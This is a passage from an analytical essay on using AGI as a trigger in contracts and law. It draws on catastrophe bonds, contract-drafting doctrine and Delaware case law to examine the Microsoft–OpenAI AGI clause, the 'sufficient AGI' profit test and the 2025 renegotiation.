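# AGI as a trigger in contracts and laws

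## What it takes to make AGI a decidable event

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. For years it was mainly a researchers' term. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, traces it to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a little-noticed 1997 article, and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who proposed it again a few years later as a book title. The term has since appeared in documents with legal force. A contract that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019 said that Microsoft's rights would change once OpenAI reached AGI. Company charters, investment agreements, wagers and legislative bills have also used AGI, or some stated level of AI capability, as a trigger, meaning an event that changes someone's rights, duties or payments.

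People write such terms because they have to settle now who gets what, without knowing when AGI will arrive. An investor who thinks AGI is remote and founders who think it is near can both accept a contract that gives the investor a share of everything up to AGI and nothing after it. The investor gives up something that seems almost worthless to the investor, and the founders keep what they value most. A company that pledges to change its conduct when AGI is close commits itself before the temptation to break the pledge is strongest. Legislators want duties that apply only to the most dangerous systems. All of these terms work only if somebody can establish, on a particular day, that the triggering event has happened.

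### Why the term resists a yes or no

AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates office workflows, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tried to capture this unevenness on one scale by comparing a system with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains and adding up the results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both have since been superseded. A contract could name a threshold on such a scale, but the total can rise while a serious weakness remains, such as long-term memory in the models of 2025, and anyone with money at stake could dispute how much each domain should count.

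Capability is also a matter of degree. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. A trigger defined as "a full day's work" would have been met at the first rate but not the second, and the drafters might never have thought to specify a rate.

The tests themselves leave room for argument. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must infer the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Both results are genuine, so if a contract set the threshold at 90% without specifying the set-up, the parties could disagree about whether the model had met it.

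The concept that the tests are meant to measure is itself disputed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" doesn't help, because there is no agreement on which humans to compare with, which tasks to include or how to add up abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work" and Google DeepMind in terms of "most cognitive tasks"; *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls such company definitions political instruments. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term that both describes and praises, so that competent speakers go on disagreeing about it however much evidence they share.

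If Gallie's point holds for AGI, better evidence will not settle what counts as AGI. Two parties can still write a contract that depends on the term, because they can agree that for their purposes AGI means a certain score on a certain test, without resolving the philosophical question. The drawback is a gap between what they measure and what they cared about.

### The five parts of a working trigger

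Insurers have long experience of that gap. In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond for Jamaica, in which investors put up $150 million that would go to the Jamaican government if a strong enough hurricane came. A grid of boxes covers the island and the sea around it, and each box has its own threshold for the air pressure at the storm's centre (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The bond pays if the storm crosses a box with its pressure below that box's threshold. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the successor bond, which has 19 such boxes and pays more for lower pressures. Wharton's *Parametric Insurance for Disasters* (2020) compares this kind of insurance with ordinary household insurance, in which the insurer sends a loss adjuster to look at the damage and pays for the loss itself.

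A working trigger of either kind has five parts: a definition of the event, a person or body that decides whether it has happened, the evidence they must use, the consequence, and a way to challenge the decision. The left-hand column below draws on the World Bank's (2025) account from when the bond paid out. The right-hand column describes a simple policy against "severe damage".

| Part | Jamaica's 2024 bond | Insurance against "severe damage" |
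|---|---|---|
| Definition | Central pressure below the threshold for a box on the storm's path | Damage that counts as "severe" |
| Who decides | AIR Worldwide, an outside calculation agent | The insurer, on a loss adjuster's report |
| Evidence | Pressure and path from the US National Hurricane Center | Inspection of the property |
| Consequence | Up to $150 million for Jamaica | Payment for the assessed loss |
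| Challenge | Little to contest beyond the data and the arithmetic | An argument over what "severe" means, in court if need be |

Nine days after Hurricane Melissa made landfall in October 2025, the agent confirmed a full payout. The bond had paid nothing for Hurricane Beryl, which passed south of the island in July 2024 and caused damage and losses that Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, puts at 1.1% of Jamaica's GDP. The two boxes Beryl crossed had thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, according to the trade publication Artemis. The storm had weakened by the time it reached them, and its pressure was too high in both. Jamaica narrowly missed a payment of $45 million. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported complaints that such bonds favour investors, since officials had declared the whole island a disaster area. The finance minister replied, in Jamaica's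 Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024), that the bond was meant for the most extreme storms and that other funds would cover this one. Insurers call the mismatch between trigger and loss basis risk. You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* treats it as something the insured accepts in exchange for a fast payment by rule.

An AGI trigger on the Jamaican pattern would name a test, a score, a tester and a software set-up. It would be decidable, but its basis risk would be large because a system might pass the test and still fail at office work. A developer can also train a model towards the test, whereas nobody can influence a hurricane. A trigger on the "severe damage" pattern stays closer to what the parties care about but leaves more room for dispute. Some legislators have tried to avoid both problems by measuring the computation used to train a model.

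### Rules, standards and deliberate vagueness

Lawyers call the two patterns rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes its test in advance, while a standard, such as "reasonable speed", leaves judgement to whoever applies it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between them as a question of whether the work of giving the law its content is done before or after people act. Rules take more work to make but less to apply, so a rule is worth making when the same question comes up thousands of times. Kaplow treated the level of detail as a separate matter. A ten-domain scoring scheme for AGI is still a rule, however detailed it is, if its drafters fix the weights beforehand.

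AGI comes up at most once in the life of a contract, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) describes the same trade-off for private deals: precise terms cost more to draft but less to litigate, and the litigation costs weigh less when the event is remote. Parties can also make litigation cheaper with the clauses described in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005), which set out who must prove what, and to what standard of proof. In a contract with a loose definition of AGI, such a clause could matter more than the definition, because the party with the burden of proof is at a large disadvantage.

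Drafting cost cannot be the whole explanation, though. Most large acquisition agreements let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse change". Sharper tests, such as a stated fall in revenue or share price, are easy to write, and lawyers have recommended them for years. The parties have billions at stake and could afford the drafting, yet Choi and Triantis found that they mostly leave the clause vague. In Pfizer's agreement to buy Wyeth, the drafters capped Wyeth's own acquisitions at $50 million apiece and specified the credit ratings that Pfizer had to hold, but they defined the adverse change as one that is "materially adverse".

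Parties could leave a term vague for several reasons. Each side can read a vague phrase in its own favor, which helps to close the deal, and bankers whose fees depend on a signature have no reason to push for precision. A negotiator who insists on precision may seem to be planning to sue. A party that expects to lose the argument during negotiations may prefer to keep a position it can litigate later, which the legal scholar Claire Hill calls a "strategic handle". Vagueness can also give each side bargaining power. The law professor Steven Davidoff argued that a buyer can use a vague clause to push the price down, while the seller can use it to deny that anything has happened.

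Choi and Triantis call this last account "somewhat confused", because one side's gain in leverage in a later renegotiation is the other side's loss, and experienced parties should see that at signing. This is a good objection to the idea that both sides come out ahead, but it has less force where one party can better foresee which side will want to dispute the term's meaning. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, a guide for drafters, Thomas (2023) first asks whether the vague term would bring a material strategic advantage, and advises choosing it if so.

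Choi and Triantis prefer a different explanation, in which the cost of going to court acts as a screen. Suppose a buyer walks away, alleging an adverse change, and the seller can spend $30 million to sue for $100 million. A seller whose business is sound might win eight times in ten, so suing is worth 80 − 30 = $50 million on average. A seller whose business really has collapsed might win only twice in ten, so suing is worth 20 − 30 = −$10 million on average, and that seller does not sue. The choice to sue is then evidence about the business that a crude earnings threshold might have missed. Both sellers would sue if a lawsuit cost $5 million, and neither would at $90 million, so the screen works only if the cost is neither too low nor too high relative to the stakes.

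Only part of this carries over to AGI. A developer does know more about its system than its partner does. But the screen works only if courts are right more often than wrong, and in disputes over a company's finances they have facts to check. If general intelligence is contested in Gallie's sense, the verdict comes closer to chance, and a party's willingness to pay to litigate a question decided by chance reveals nothing about the system.

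### Experts, arbitrators and courts

Parties who trust neither a crude threshold nor a judge can appoint a specialist to decide, a procedure called expert determination. *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc.* (2023) explains how this differs from arbitration under Delaware law, which governs many American acquisitions. An expert answers a specific factual question within their own field, typically what something is worth. An arbitrator acts as a judge would, ruling on both law and fact, and can award damages. A Scottish appeal court, quoted in the trade magazine Building, added that an arbitrator ordinarily decides on what the parties submit, while an expert may also investigate. This is useful for AGI clauses because an expert could test the model.

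The choice also affects how final the answer is. Delaware courts leave an expert's factual findings alone unless they find something like fraud or bad faith, but they decide the meaning of the contract without deferring to the expert. They defer far more to arbitrators, and the Delaware Supreme Court's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (2026) cites an earlier description of the review of arbitrators' decisions as among the narrowest in American law. By contrast, appeals courts fully review a trial judge's reading of a contract. *Expert Determination*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, adds that a mere mistake is not grounds for challenging an expert's decision, so many contracts make an exception for "manifest error".

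A process is not arbitration just because the contract calls it that. In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a contract that sent disputes over a performance payment to an accountant and described the result as an arbitration award. The court treated the accountant as an expert rather than an arbitrator. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), the accountant could measure revenue and interpret terms tied to the calculation, while the court kept for itself the claims that the buyer had broken its promises.

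This division works poorly for AGI. Whether a system completed 80% of a set of tasks is a question of fact, but whether that amounts to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work" is largely a question of what the words mean, which a court could decide afresh under the reasoning in *Terrell*. An AI expert panel's decision may therefore be less final than its members suppose, unless the contract makes them arbitrators or gives them a definition that leaves little to interpret.

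*Terrell* also matters for contracts that let one side decide. Jason Terrell, a former director of Kiromic, claimed options on about a million shares, and the company replied that a later agreement had cancelled them. That agreement gave the final decision to a committee of the company's own board, which ruled for the company without giving reasons. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to treat the committee's decision as beyond review. It also cited an older principle that a party with discretion to decide whether a condition has occurred must do so in good faith. A board with the power to decide whether AGI has been achieved would have the same duty if Delaware law governed the contract.

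### Three disputes that look alike

A dispute over a vague term may arise because people honestly disagree about its meaning, because the drafters chose to leave it vague, or because one party later stands to gain from a dispute. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, since everyone involved will claim to be reading the words plainly. They can also overlap. Vagueness that both sides accepted at signing may let one of them start a dispute for its own advantage years later. The acquisition cases that Choi and Triantis collect give some idea of what evidence to look for.

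If a disagreement is honest, people with nothing at stake should also disagree, and the parties' readings should have differed before they knew which one would benefit them. In 2001, Tyson Foods tried to abandon its purchase of the meatpacker IBP. Tyson plainly wanted to escape the deal, but whether the contract allowed it to was not an easy question. IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen 64% in a year, which a fair-minded reader could call a material adverse change. The Delaware court looked to the longer term, found no such change, and made Tyson complete the deal.

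The evidence that drafters chose to be vague is in the negotiating record, especially in precise wording that someone proposed and someone else struck out. Precise terms elsewhere in the same document, as in the Pfizer agreement, show that the drafters could be exact when they wanted to, but not why they left another term vague. They may have wanted flexibility, or they may have failed to agree on a number.

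When a party starts a dispute for gain, the evidence tends to be in the timing and in how that party obtained its supporting evidence. In 2008 Hexion, a chemicals company, wanted to escape its $10.6 billion purchase of Huntsman, whose annual earnings had slipped by 3%. Hexion hired advisers to assess Huntsman's solvency, and the judge reprimanded it for selecting and influencing its experts to get the opinion it needed. A financial gain at the end is weaker evidence of the motive. The investment firm Lone Star invoked an adverse change against the lender Accredited Home Lenders and got the price down from about $400 million to $295 million. But Accredited's own filing had included its auditors' warning that the company might not survive, so Lone Star's claim was not plainly opportunistic.

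A change of position is also suggestive, and courts may hold it against the party that makes it. In *Fortis*, the sellers' representative insisted in the lower court that the parties had agreed to arbitration, then argued on appeal that the clause called only for an expert. The Delaware Supreme Court held the representative to its first position, even though new case law, including *Terrell*, had appeared in between and offered an innocent explanation for the change. For AGI, the corresponding record would be what each party said about comparable systems before any right depended on whether a system was AGI, what its internal tests showed at the time, and whether its view of AGI changed when its share of the money changed.

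## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2017 its founders had concluded that building AGI would take more money than donors would give, and in March 2019 the company announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested four months later. The provisions tied to AGI, known as the AGI clause, date from that deal.

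For years, outsiders knew about the clause mainly from OpenAI's brief public statements and anonymous sources in the press. Better evidence emerged in 2026 from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission. The 2019 contract became public as a trial exhibit, and a January 2026 court order gives the sums and the sequence of agreements. Information about the second test, "sufficient AGI", which the parties reportedly added in 2023, still comes from press reports.

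### The 2019 agreement

The judge's order in *Musk v. Altman*, published by FindLaw, describes two linked agreements from July 2019. Under an investment agreement, Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI LP in return for the right to up to $20 billion of its profits. Under a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, Microsoft promised to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier. In exchange, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source.

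Microsoft could license only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, a summary of a July 2025 Ars Technica article, states that once OpenAI achieved AGI, it could limit Microsoft's access to future technology. Both descriptions imply that Microsoft would have kept the models it already had.

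According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The drafters took the phrase, with one small change, from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's position that the board of its nonprofit would determine when the company had attained AGI.

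To declare AGI, the nonprofit's directors would probably have compared a new OpenAI system's test results with the definition and resolved that the system met it. That system, and presumably any more capable successor, would then have fallen outside Microsoft's licence, though Microsoft could have kept selling products built on the earlier models. Microsoft's customers would have noticed nothing on the first day, but over the following months OpenAI would have offered better products that Microsoft could not.

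The amount Microsoft stood to lose under the clause grew substantially between 2019 and 2023. In March 2021 it invested another $2 billion, with a right to as much as $12 billion in return, and the parties amended the collaboration agreement to widen its commercial rights. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion, and a second amendment gave it broader rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Even if the definition had not changed, a clause that in 2019 limited a one-year licence to a single model now applied to a $13 billion investment.

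### Why both sides signed

OpenAI needed money for computing power. It said in its announcement that building a product was the most obvious way to cover the cost, but it rejected this option because it would have changed the company's focus. Licensing pre-AGI technology brought in capital while reserving AGI itself for OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI had told investors the same thing before Microsoft invested. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a term sheet for OpenAI LP that Sam Altman, another founder, sent to Musk in August 2018. In it, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something close to a donation, because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. But Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read the term sheet and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".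 In October 2020, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise".

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an email that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. He also complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips. The same emails show concern about losing out to Amazon's cloud business. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and found that Microsoft had pursued, rebuffed and backed OpenAI at different times.

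People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in 2025 gave a second account. According to Futurism's summary, some Microsoft executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company accepted it because it was so far behind in AI in 2019. The two accounts are compatible, since doubts about enforcement would have made a clause about a remote event even easier to accept. Scott's email is better evidence because it was private and had nothing to do with the later quarrel. The Journal's sources spoke while Microsoft was trying to get rid of the clause, when it was useful for the company to have it believed that its executives had always thought the clause unenforceable.

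The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* reports trial testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about an April 2022 email in which he worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. To someone with that worry, by the time of the 2023 investment, staying out of the partnership looked more dangerous than a clause about AGI. Some of his colleagues may have given the clause little thought. Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives contain the words "we are effectively owning", and the judge presumed that the missing object was OpenAI. If so, they were overlooking the OpenAI board's power to withhold the company's most valuable product.

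### Reading the definition

The contract changes the Charter's wording only by replacing the plural "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" with the singular "a highly autonomous system". Under the Charter's wording, a company with separate systems for law, accounting and programming could argue that together they meet the test. The contract requires one system to meet it alone, which suits Microsoft. The parties could still argue about what counts as one system. For example, users would regard a product that passes each request to one of several specialised models as a single system, but the engineers who built it would regard it as several.

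"Highly autonomous" leaves unclear how much human supervision a system may have. A system might run a company's accounts for a month while a person must approve every payment. The approval may reflect a weakness in the system or only the company's legal caution, and the definition gives no way to tell which. It also does not specify how long a system must work unaided or how often it must succeed. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much those two choices can affect whether a system qualifies.

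Like "human-level", "outperforms humans" does not specify which humans. If they include professionals who use AI, the standard rises as AI improves. Performance could also mean quality, speed or cost. If a translation system's work is slightly worse than a good translator's but costs a hundredth as much, most customers would say the system outperforms people, while most translators would disagree.

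In its announcement on the day of the deal, OpenAI described AGI as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and to master more fields than any one human could. This standard could be easier to meet than the contract's, since a system might reach expert level in a dozen sciences and still be unable to do most paid work. It could also be harder, because the contract does not mention experts.

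The hardest part of the definition to interpret is "most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half, but the phrase doesn't specify how to measure the work, for example by jobs or by wages. In an invented economy of 100 workers, 60 do hands-on work such as cleaning, building and nursing for $40,000 a year each, and 40 work at desks for $80,000 each. If a new AI system outperforms people at all of the desk work and none of the rest, that work accounts for 40% of jobs but about 57% of wages.

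If the parties count jobs, the system covers 40% of them and is not AGI. If they count wages, it covers $3.2 million of $5.6 million, or 57%, and is AGI. If they count tasks, the result depends on how the list divides the work. With 50 desk tasks and 40 hands-on tasks, the system covers 56%, but if an analyst divides the same hands-on work into 60 tasks, the share drops to 45%. None of these readings is unreasonable. The phrase "economically valuable" tends to support counting wages, and "work" could support any of the three.

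A count by wages can also shift once a cheap system can do desk work, because employers may then pay people less for it. If desk salaries in the example fall by half, desk work makes up only $1.6 million of a $4 million total, or 40%, and the same system no longer qualifies. The parties would therefore need to fix the date of the comparison. The 2019 economy would be a stable baseline, though it would look less like the actual economy over time. A count by wages also leaves out valuable unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children.

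According to unnamed people cited in The Algorithm Age's *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. On a plain reading of the definition, a system that beats people only at programming, which is one occupation, does not outperform them at most economically valuable work, however that work is counted. The executives would have needed a further argument, perhaps that a good enough programmer can write software to do most other jobs. Even that would not fit the definition well, because it is about what a system does rather than what it could lead to.

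Willison, a software developer who has traced OpenAI's public wording about AGI from 2019 to 2026, says the Charter's definition is a problem for an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived. Drafters can use a loose definition if they choose carefully who applies it, and this contract apparently relied on OpenAI's board to apply it.

### The board's decision and Microsoft's answer

Reports agree that OpenAI had the right to make the initial decision on whether AGI had been reached. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the board as having sole authority to declare AGI. The Algorithm Age adds that the board had to make the declaration in good faith and that Microsoft could easily sue in response. The good-faith condition comes from press reports rather than the exhibit, so it deserves some caution, though such conditions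 are common in contracts where one side makes the decision.

Good faith would have required the directors to believe that the system fitted the definition, but not to be right. The definition is so loose that they could easily have believed this honestly. In the invented economy above, a director who thinks wages are the natural measure of economic value could honestly declare AGI, while one who counts jobs could honestly refuse.

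The directors also had little reason to prefer Microsoft's reading. The 2018 term sheet for investors stated that the board owed its fiduciary duties (the legal duties of loyalty and care) only to the nonprofit. If that was still the case when the question arose, only the contract could have required the directors to consider Microsoft's losses.

One way Microsoft could have challenged a declaration of AGI in court was to show, from OpenAI's own records, that the directors did not believe it. That argument would have been stronger if they had made the declaration the week before a lucrative deal with another cloud company, and much weaker if they had followed the advice of outside scientists.

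Microsoft's other option was to accept that the directors were honest but argue that they had misread the contract. Whether this succeeded would have depended on how much the contract left to the board. If the parties had agreed that the board's view was final, a judge would have had little to examine apart from the directors' honesty. If they had only said that the board would make the determination, a judge might have felt free to interpret "most economically valuable work" independently. If Delaware law governed the contract, the *Terrell* ruling on Kiromic's board committee would have helped Microsoft.

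A lawsuit would have taken years, and the new system might have been obsolete by the end. Microsoft would probably have asked the court for an interim order preserving its access until judgment, and winning that order could have mattered more than winning the case. Microsoft also had leverage outside court, because OpenAI trained and ran its models on computers that Microsoft supplied and at first could not turn to another cloud provider. Microsoft could not have switched those computers off without breaking its own promises, but it could have refused to supply the additional ones that OpenAI continually needed.

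In February 2025, Nadella hinted at Microsoft's likely response to a declaration of AGI when he said on a podcast that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for the companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves. If reports about the 2023 amendment are right, Microsoft already had some protection against an early declaration by then.

### Sufficient AGI and the profit test

The reported amendment created a higher tier called "sufficient AGI". The Algorithm Age explains that OpenAI could declare it when its systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft the future profits it was entitled to. Microsoft reportedly had to agree, but could not unreasonably withhold its agreement. If so, OpenAI had to present evidence, and a court could examine whether Microsoft had a good reason for rejecting it, whereas at the first tier OpenAI's board decided and Microsoft could object afterwards.

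Microsoft gave up its claim to AGI in 2019, when it thought AGI was remote. After ChatGPT, that assumption was less safe. The new test reduced the risk to Microsoft because it was based on profits, so the company could at least expect its full return if OpenAI reached the higher tier. But the test was less closely tied to intelligence, since a very popular product of modest ability could meet it, and competitors with similar systems could keep a brilliant one from meeting it by forcing prices down.

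Press accounts give two figures for the sum involved. The Next Web refers to a projected return of $92 billion on Microsoft's $13 billion investment, while Slashdot gives a threshold of $100 billion in profits. According to the judge's order, Microsoft's three investments carried maximum returns of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, which add up to the $92 billion. That figure is therefore the most Microsoft could receive, and "projected" makes it sound too much like a forecast.

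The order also suggests where the second figure may come from. The $60 billion cap was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. If the first increase took effect that month, the cap rose to $72 billion and the total rose from $92 billion to $104 billion. A reporter could reasonably round either total to $100 billion. If the threshold followed the caps and the growth compounded, it would have reached about $118 billion in January 2026 and $136 billion a year later, so OpenAI would have had to show more the longer it waited.

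Two other readings would give much larger numbers. The first counts all the profits OpenAI would have to earn, not just those it would pay to Microsoft. If, for illustration, Microsoft received half of every dollar OpenAI distributed, OpenAI would have to earn $184 billion to pay it $92 billion. The second counts every investor's maximum return, not just Microsoft's. That threshold might have been higher still, because an OpenAI witness put the overall profit cap for OpenAI LP "north of $250 billion".

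Sources also disagree about whether the money had to be already earned. Slashdot's summary has the threshold met when AI "generates" $100 billion, whereas The Algorithm Age and Futurism both describe systems capable of producing that sum. The first version requires adding up past profits, while the second lets OpenAI qualify on a forecast, which depends mostly on its assumptions.

In this illustrative example, which uses no figures from OpenAI, a new system is expected to earn a $10 billion profit in its first year. The table shows its total profit over different periods if that profit grows by 30% or 60% a year.

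| Annual growth | Four years | Five years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $62 billion | $90 billion | $128 billion |
| 60% | $93 billion | $158 billion | $263 billion |

Over five years, the slower forecast falls just short of $92 billion and the faster one easily exceeds it. Growth of about 31% would reach $92 billion, and about 37% would reach $104 billion. Nobody can forecast the sales of a new technology that precisely, so two honest analysts could easily disagree about whether the threshold would be met.

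The forecast period matters as much as the growth rate. At 30% growth, the system fails the test over five years but passes comfortably over six. At 60%, it reaches $92 billion in four years. The contract's forecast period, if it had one, is not public. Without one, almost any profitable system would pass given a long enough forecast.

Accounting choices could also decide the result. If OpenAI had to deduct 40% of the system's earnings for research on its successors, the five-year total at 60% growth would drop from $158 billion to $95 billion, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. Discounting future profits at 10% a year, as investors normally do, would reduce the $158 billion to about $110 billion. OpenAI would have the best information for these estimates and the strongest motive to make them optimistic. Microsoft would have the opposite motive, but a duty not to refuse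 unreasonably would force it to criticise particular assumptions, since a flat refusal would look unreasonable to a judge.

Despite its weaknesses, the profit test is easier to litigate than the 2019 definition. Courts regularly hear disputes over business forecasts, which can be compared with later sales, but no court has a settled method for deciding whether a machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

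### The bar on Microsoft's own AGI

Microsoft was more exposed because it could not freely build a replacement. The main evidence for this restriction is that it was later removed. When the companies revised their partnership in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed among the new terms that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The Decoder called this a significant shift from the earlier agreements.

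A bar of this kind has a similar problem to the definition. If it forbade Microsoft only from building a system that met the contract's definition of AGI, it would have had no effect until Microsoft had built one. If it forbade Microsoft from working towards AGI, it might have covered almost any ambitious AI research, and the companies would have had to argue about Microsoft's intentions.

The bar also made a declaration by OpenAI's board more threatening to Microsoft. A company that loses a supplier can usually have its own engineers build a replacement, but Microsoft risked losing access to OpenAI's best system after years in which it had promised not to develop an equivalent. Even if the restriction ended on the day of the declaration, Microsoft would have started well behind.

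## The renegotiation and the expert panel of October 2025

By 2024 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns, into a company that could issue ordinary shares. Funding depended on the change, including half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank. Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to accept the plan. The talks with Microsoft lasted nearly a year, and *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) calls them OpenAI's main obstacle.

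Delay hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft, because OpenAI could lose promised investment while Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. Windows Central's *Microsoft wants to cut OpenAI's "AGI escape hatch"* reports that people at OpenAI described holding out as Microsoft's "nuclear option", and that Microsoft was ready to abandon the talks and continue under the existing contract. OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sue Microsoft over anticompetitive behaviour.

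The AGI clause made waiting risky for Microsoft too. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* describes a declaration by OpenAI's board as the only risk to Microsoft's access before 2030. Threatening a declaration could work even if OpenAI was likely to lose in court. If, to use invented figures, Microsoft valued its access at $100 billion and gave a declaration a one-in-five chance of surviving a lawsuit, removing the threat would be worth about $20 billion to Microsoft, before legal costs. But carrying out the threat would have hurt OpenAI as well, because it would have been fighting its main supplier of computing power while asking investors for money.

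### The Five Levels paper

In July 2024 the press described a five-level scale that OpenAI used to track its progress. The levels were chatbots, systems that reason, agents that act, innovators that help invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) asked where AGI belonged on the scale, and whether it might be level 4. It also noted that researchers at Google DeepMind had published a very different scale.

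WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had drafted but not released "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", a research paper on the scale. The magazine's sources said some people thought the paper could complicate a later declaration of AGI.

The paper would have given Microsoft a description of advanced AI written by OpenAI's own staff before any declaration was at stake. If the board had later declared AGI based on a level 3 system, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked why OpenAI had once thought there were two more levels to come. A graded scale also makes it harder to argue that AGI arrives on a particular day, and the contract depended on there being such a day.

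An OpenAI spokesperson gave WIRED a different explanation, saying that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages of AI and agree on terms for them, and that the document was not a scientific research paper. The spokesperson said the company was now working on empirical, reproducible ways to measure progress.

That explanation is plausible, since research organisations often shelve drafts. OpenAI also published part of the supposedly awkward idea in a March 2025 blog post, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, where it wrote that it now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. It would hardly have published this if it had wanted to hide its belief in gradual progress from Microsoft. But the passage contains no levels or criteria that anyone could use to dispute a particular declaration of AGI, so it committed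 OpenAI to much less than the paper would have.

Both accounts could be true, because the draft could have been both scientifically weak and legally inconvenient. If WIRED's sources were right about the worry, the contract gave some of the people best placed to say what AGI would look like a financial reason not to put it in writing.

### A low bar and a high one

The coding agent that OpenAI executives reportedly discussed as grounds for a declaration would have been a low bar for AGI, whereas Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, preferred a very high one. In *Satya Nadella*, the February 2025 podcast on which he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones, he told Patel that his benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so growth at that rate would add about $10 trillion of output a year.

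Nadella's benchmark of 10% growth is a poor substitute for the contract's definition. The definition concerns what a system can do, while growth also depends on how quickly companies reorganise their work around it. Nadella said in the same interview that this reorganisation was the real difficulty. An AI system could therefore outperform people at most work for years before growth approached 10%. He was also loose about the figure, mentioning 7% and 5% in the same answer.

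The high bar for AGI suited Microsoft, which would have kept its rights until AGI was achieved. Nadella's scepticism was probably sincere, though. Microsoft's Kevin Scott had been just as doubtful in private when the company had much less to lose.

OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder, but two months later his company signed a new contract that still relied on the term. In the same period, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of having a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". This suggests that by late 2025 the term mattered to OpenAI more for contracts than for setting technical goals.

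Press reports support the conclusion that OpenAI used the clause to gain leverage in the negotiations, much as Microsoft used its consent to the restructuring, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI was willing to declare AGI without believing it. The reports of a possible declaration came while OpenAI needed concessions, and a coding agent was a poor fit for the definition. But executives are entitled to discuss the options their contract gives them, and OpenAI never made the declaration. Much of the evidence also comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters during the negotiations, when each side gained by making the other look unreasonable.

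### What the companies agreed

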